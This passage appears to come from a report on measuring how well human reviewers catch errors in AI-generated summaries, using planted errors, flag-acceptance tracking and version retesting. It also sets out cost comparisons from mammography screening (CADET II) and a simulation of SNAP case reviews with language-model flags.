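Planting errors takes much less work than rechecking passed summaries. If the firm slips 100 summaries with known errors into a year's ordinary work and the reviewer catches 88, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 80% to 94%. That is nearly as precise as the estimate from rechecking 2,000 passed summaries. A hundred planted summaries among 50,000 are also too few to make errors noticeably more common.

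Planted errors test how well reviewers catch those errors, which may differ from how well they catch real ones. Invented errors tend to be conspicuous, so the firm should copy real errors from its past audits, including omissions. It should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when, and it must remove the planted errors before anything reaches a customer.

The firm can also use planted errors to test whether a reviewer relies on the tool. It can hide the flag on a random half of the planted errors that the tool detects, so that the flagged and unflagged halves are equally hard on average. If a reviewer who used to catch 80% without the tool now catches 95% of the flagged half and 50% of the unflagged half, the absence of a flag is causing the reviewer to miss errors.

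The share of flags that a reviewer accepts is easy to record but hard to interpret. Green describes official guidance under which a decision counts as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But rejecting many flags doesn't show that a reviewer is doing a proper job. The firm's tool flags 120 summaries, of which 42 contain an error, so a reviewer who accepted 35% of the flags at random would have the same acceptance rate as a perfect reviewer.

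Changes in the figure are more useful. If acceptance drifts from 35% towards 90%, the reviewer has probably stopped checking, unless the tool has improved. The firm should also count the errors the reviewer finds in unflagged summaries. A fall towards zero would suggest that the reviewer no longer reads those summaries properly, though it could also mean that the tool now catches nearly everything. The firm could tell which by planting errors in unflagged summaries and checking whether the reviewer finds them.

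Earlier test results are no longer a safe guide once the tool or the material changes, as happened with Google's mammography software at the London sites. Language models change even faster. A supplier may replace the model behind the flagging tool, or the firm may switch the model that writes the summaries, and the new model may make fewer but subtler errors.

A sensible minimum is to keep a fixed set of summaries with known errors and test every new version of the tool on them before anyone uses that version. This takes minutes and shows whether the tool has become worse at flagging. It can't show how the reviewer will respond, so a large change to the tool also calls for a new round of planted errors. If the model that writes the summaries changes, the fixed set needs new examples.

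The AI Act will require some follow-up of this kind. Suppliers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

### What the second reader's time is worth

Other costs can cancel out the savings in labour from replacing the second reader. Guerriero and colleagues calculated the costs for CADET II, in which one reader with software found about as many cancers as two readers but called back five more women per 1,000. The table shows the change in cost per 1,000 women screened, at 2007–08 prices, for units screening 30,000 to 40,000 women a year and for those screening 5,000 to 20,000.

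| Replacing the second reader with software | Large unit | Small unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | −£1,176 | −£1,176 |
| Further tests for the extra women called back | +£764 | +£764 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£475 | +£764 |
| Maintenance | +£144 | +£217 |
| Training | +£20 | +£20 |
| Total | +£227 | +£590 |

A reading took just under a minute, so removing one saved little more than £1 per woman, while each extra call-back cost £153. In a large unit, the software would have covered its cost if it caused no more than three and a half extra call-backs per 1,000 women. Modern software that causes no extra call-backs would save money at these prices.

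Other inputs could also reverse the result. In a large unit, the software would save £320 per 1,000 women if every reader were a radiologist, whose time costs more, but would cost £849 more if every reader were a breast clinician or specialist radiographer. When Guerriero and colleagues varied all the inputs together, the software had only an 8% chance of being cost-effective in large units. They left out the cost of arbitration, which probably makes double reading look cheaper than it is.

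They also assumed that the two arrangements find equally many cancers, so the cost of a missed cancer hardly affects their result. The firm has to include the cost of a missed error. Suppose its second reviewer costs £7,500 per 1,000 summaries and the tool, including the time spent on its flags, costs £1,500. Switching then saves £6,000 per 1,000 summaries. If the assisted reviewer finds 44 errors in those summaries and the pair finds 46, the switch is worthwhile only if a missed error costs the firm and its customers less than £3,000.

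Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews is far more favourable to flags. States can have an experienced worker check a case before paying benefits, but they can't afford to check everything. The simulation compares three ways to direct these checks:

- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest for errors.
- A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check.
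- Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk ranking brought 25, and flags alone brought 19. Where the combined method and risk ranking both succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so they make nearly eight corrections an hour. Searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so reviewers would succeed only three times an hour even if every part they searched had an error. Nobody has measured these rates for a tool that reads SNAP files, and Chohlas-Wood says it remains an open question whether AI can find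 the errors reliably enough. The combined method stays cheaper in most jurisdictions when the simulation varies many of its other inputs, but the simulation never varies the share of flags that are real, which is 35% for the firm's tool. The costs also exclude building the system.

The simulation doesn't include two independent reviewers, so it can't show whether flags could replace one. When reviewers relied only on flags, those in Massachusetts ran out of detectable errors before the state reached the threshold. If an applicant never mentions a job, the file contains no discrepancy for the tool to flag. The combined method finds some of these errors because reviewers also search cases without flags. But in flagged cases they check only the flag, so they miss an undisclosed job in the same file.
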